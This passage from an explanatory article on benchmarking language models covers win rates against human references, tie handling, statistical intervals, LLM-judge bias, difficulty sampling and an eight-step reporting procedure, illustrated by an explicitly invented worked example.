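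Aya's average lead rose from 0.18 to 0.32 with one translator, but only to between 0.20 and 0.26 with the others. More than half of the largest rise came from Chinese, where Gemma's original lead was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that Aya does better with translated prompts because it was trained on such text. It may also matter that the translator with the largest effect was a bigger model from Aya's family. Poor translation alone can't explain the effect, since NLLB's translations scored slightly lower on the metric XCOMET but changed the lead less.

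Another experiment compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages. A few prompts were enough to show a significant difference in Hebrew, because Aya's lead there was 0.93, but 300 were not enough in Chinese. If there are no ties, 300 prompts can distinguish a lead from zero only when it exceeds about 0.11, or roughly 56% wins to 44% losses.

A statistically significant lead can still result from a poor choice of settings. The researchers generated these answers at a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model's choice of words fairly random, and later found that this had hurt Qwen's performance. In Japanese, Qwen led by 10 points at a temperature of 0, but Aya led by 43 points at 1.0. The winner also changed in Portuguese. All four leads in these two languages were statistically significant. The Hebrew lead came from the same setup, so it may be inflated too.

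Kreutzer and colleagues condensed their advice into a checklist. Developers should use prompts that people wrote or edited in each language, check the quality of any translations, and choose metrics that work in all the languages. They should report significance, statistical power and the variation between repeated samples. Alongside averages, they should give separate scores for each language and task and state which languages each model supports. They should also examine the outputs to find the reasons behind a score. To let others repeat the work, they should publish the code, exact prompts, model versions, outputs, scores for each prompt and any human judgments they can share.

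The checklist has no specific items on the quality of the reference, the order of the answers or the treatment of ties, though a win rate against a reference needs items on all three.

### Choosing harder prompts

Good reporting can't help much if the prompts are so easy that the models score alike. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that the best system in each language at WMT 2024 almost always scored between 90 and 100 out of 100. For 2025, the organisers, Kocmi and colleagues, therefore introduced difficulty sampling. They used Sentinel-src-25, a neural model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. They averaged its predictions over the paragraphs of each document, kept the hardest documents, and discarded garbled ones by hand. They did this for news, speech and social media, but had too few texts to do it for other kinds of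 text.

Difficulty predictions are useful but rough. When an earlier version of Sentinel ranked texts by difficulty, its rankings had an average tau of 0.18 with human scores, compared with 0.12 for text length and 0.08 for GPT-4o. Even a perfect prediction of each text's average score would reach only 0.22, because different systems struggle with different texts.

Harder texts leave more room for systems to differ, but all systems may still fail equally on them. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* measured success by how far average scores fell and how many perfect translations remained, not by how well the selected texts separated the systems. WMT addressed separation more directly with a second selection, having annotators rate only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most from one another.

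The main drawback is that the test no longer represents ordinary work. The selected texts tend to be long, and they may not be equally hard for every system. They also make a comparison with people less fair, because text difficulty correlated more strongly between two machine systems (tau of 0.15 to 0.22) than between a machine and a human translator (0.11 to 0.14). If developers select prompts because models do badly on them, models will probably do worse against a human opponent than they would on ordinary prompts.

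Developers can limit this drawback by sampling hard prompts at a higher but known rate, instead of keeping only the hardest. Suppose 20% of ordinary requests are hard, and a model wins 60% of those and 90% of the rest. Its win rate on ordinary requests is 84%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of hard and easy prompts, it would win 75%, but anyone could recover the 84% by weighting the two groups by their shares of ordinary requests. If the benchmark had only hard prompts, the model would win 60%, and nobody could calculate the 84% without results on easy prompts.

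### A procedure in eight steps

Research supports the first seven steps to varying degrees. The last rests on judgment.

1. **State what the reference does and who wrote it.** Readers need to know whether outputs must resemble the reference or beat it, or whether the judge consults it. They also need to know whether its author wrote from scratch or corrected machine output, as WMT encouraged for its 2026 references. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic scorer that gave corrected translations an average rank of 1.3 and from-scratch ones 13.3. An automatic ranking doesn't show which kind is really better, but so large a gap is reason enough to report which kind a benchmark uses. Kanojia and colleagues published the origin of every pseudo-reference they built, and a preference benchmark could do the same for its answers.

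2. **Have people rate the reference blind among the outputs.** They should use an absolute scale, because a win rate can't show whether the opponent was any good. WMT's human references have ranked anywhere from first to 12th, and Kim and colleagues found material missing from the source in all nine sets of references they examined. LLM judges are a poor substitute for these raters. At WMT 2025, two of them gave the Icelandic reference the second-lowest average of 13 references, but people rated it almost 10 points above the best system. The raters should score accuracy and style separately, since *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that rankings changed with the rating method and that machine translations now surpass the human reference in accuracy.

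3. **Choose an opponent that suits the question.** A mid-ranked model usually separates other models best, but only human work can show how models compare with people. A benchmark with both aims could use two opponents and publish two win rates. That last suggestion is a judgment.

4. **Judge every pair in both orders.** Kreutzer and colleagues confirmed that the order of the answers can change win rates substantially. Randomising the order cancels the bias on average, but it hides how often the judge contradicts itself. Running both orders doubles the cost and reveals it.

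5. **State the tie rule and publish the wins, ties and losses.** Readers can then apply another rule themselves. The rule matters more as models become harder to tell apart. Kreutzer and colleagues found that ties in Chatbot Arena rose from 29% of votes in 2023 to 40% in 2024, averaged over the six most common languages.

6. **Give an interval based on the number of prompts.** Several verdicts on one prompt don't count as several prompts, as the dispute over Microsoft's parity claim showed. To compare two models, developers should test the difference between them on the same prompts. They should also allow for the number of tests. Twenty equally good models make 190 pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false differences on average.

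7. **Recheck the judge against people on the current top models.** Kreutzer and colleagues compared four LLM judges with Arena voters in 18 languages. Average agreement was only 0.20 to 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best judge varied by language. Agreement also tends to fall when models are close in quality, so an old validation may be too optimistic. Repeating the check whenever a new model takes the lead seems sensible, but that timing is a judgment. Where the task demands expertise, the raters should be experts.

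8. **Set a rule in advance for retiring the reference.** For example, a benchmark could stop ranking models against an opponent once three of them exceed 85%, or once blind raters place the opponent below half of the models. These thresholds are arbitrary. The case for having some rule is that strong models bunch together near 100%, and that a developer who decides later can keep whichever opponent flatters its own model. At the changeover, the developer should test the same models against both opponents. The old one can still show whether a new model beats human work.

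### An invented example: 82% against human answers

Suppose a developer announces that its model has "an 82% win rate against human answers" on a benchmark of 500 prompts. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the prompts are a random sample of some kind of work and each counts once as a success or a failure, the 95% interval is

$$0.82\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times0.18}{500}}=0.82\pm0.034$$

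or about 79% to 85%. A reader may conclude that the benchmark would probably give a similar score on another 500 prompts of the same kind. The announcement doesn't yet show that the model's answers are better than people's, or even that the judge preferred most of them.

The most important missing figures are the counts behind the percentage. Suppose the developer then reports 250 wins, 160 ties and 90 losses, having counted ties as wins.

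| Treatment of ties | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 82% | 79–85% |
| Ties dropped | 74% | 69–78% |
| Ties as half | 66% | 63–69% |
| Wins only | 50% | 46–54% |

The model still won far more often than it lost, but the judge preferred its answers on only half of the prompts. The reader also needs to know how the ties arose. If 120 of them were split verdicts, in which the judge chose whichever answer came first, a single run with the model's answer always first would have produced 370 outright wins, or 74%. A run with the model's answer always second would have produced 250, or 50%.

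The quality of the human answers also matters. Suppose blind raters find 100 of them unfit for use, and the model won or tied on 98 of those prompts and on 312 of the other 400 (78%). Bad references would then explain only a small part of the score. If they had found half of the human answers unfit, the claim would mean much less.

The interval also doesn't account for disagreement between the judge and people. Suppose experts compare the answers to 100 randomly chosen prompts and credit the model with a win or tie on 70, while the judge credits it on 82 of the same prompts. The experts' figure has an interval of about 61% to 79%. The judge's apparent bias of 12 points is much larger than the 3.4-point margin in the announcement, and more prompts wouldn't reduce that bias.

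Finally, the reader may want to know whether the model is better than a rival that scored 79% on the same prompts. Their separate intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle the question. If only the first model succeeds on $b$ of the $n$ prompts, and only the rival succeeds on $c$, the difference and its 95% margin are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b=45$ and $c=30$, the lead is 3 points, give or take 3.4, so it could be due to chance. With $b=20$ and $c=5$, the lead is also 3 points, but give or take only 1.9, so the first model is probably better on prompts like these. A leaderboard that shows only 82% and 79% would look the same in both cases, so readers need the verdict on each prompt to tell them apart.
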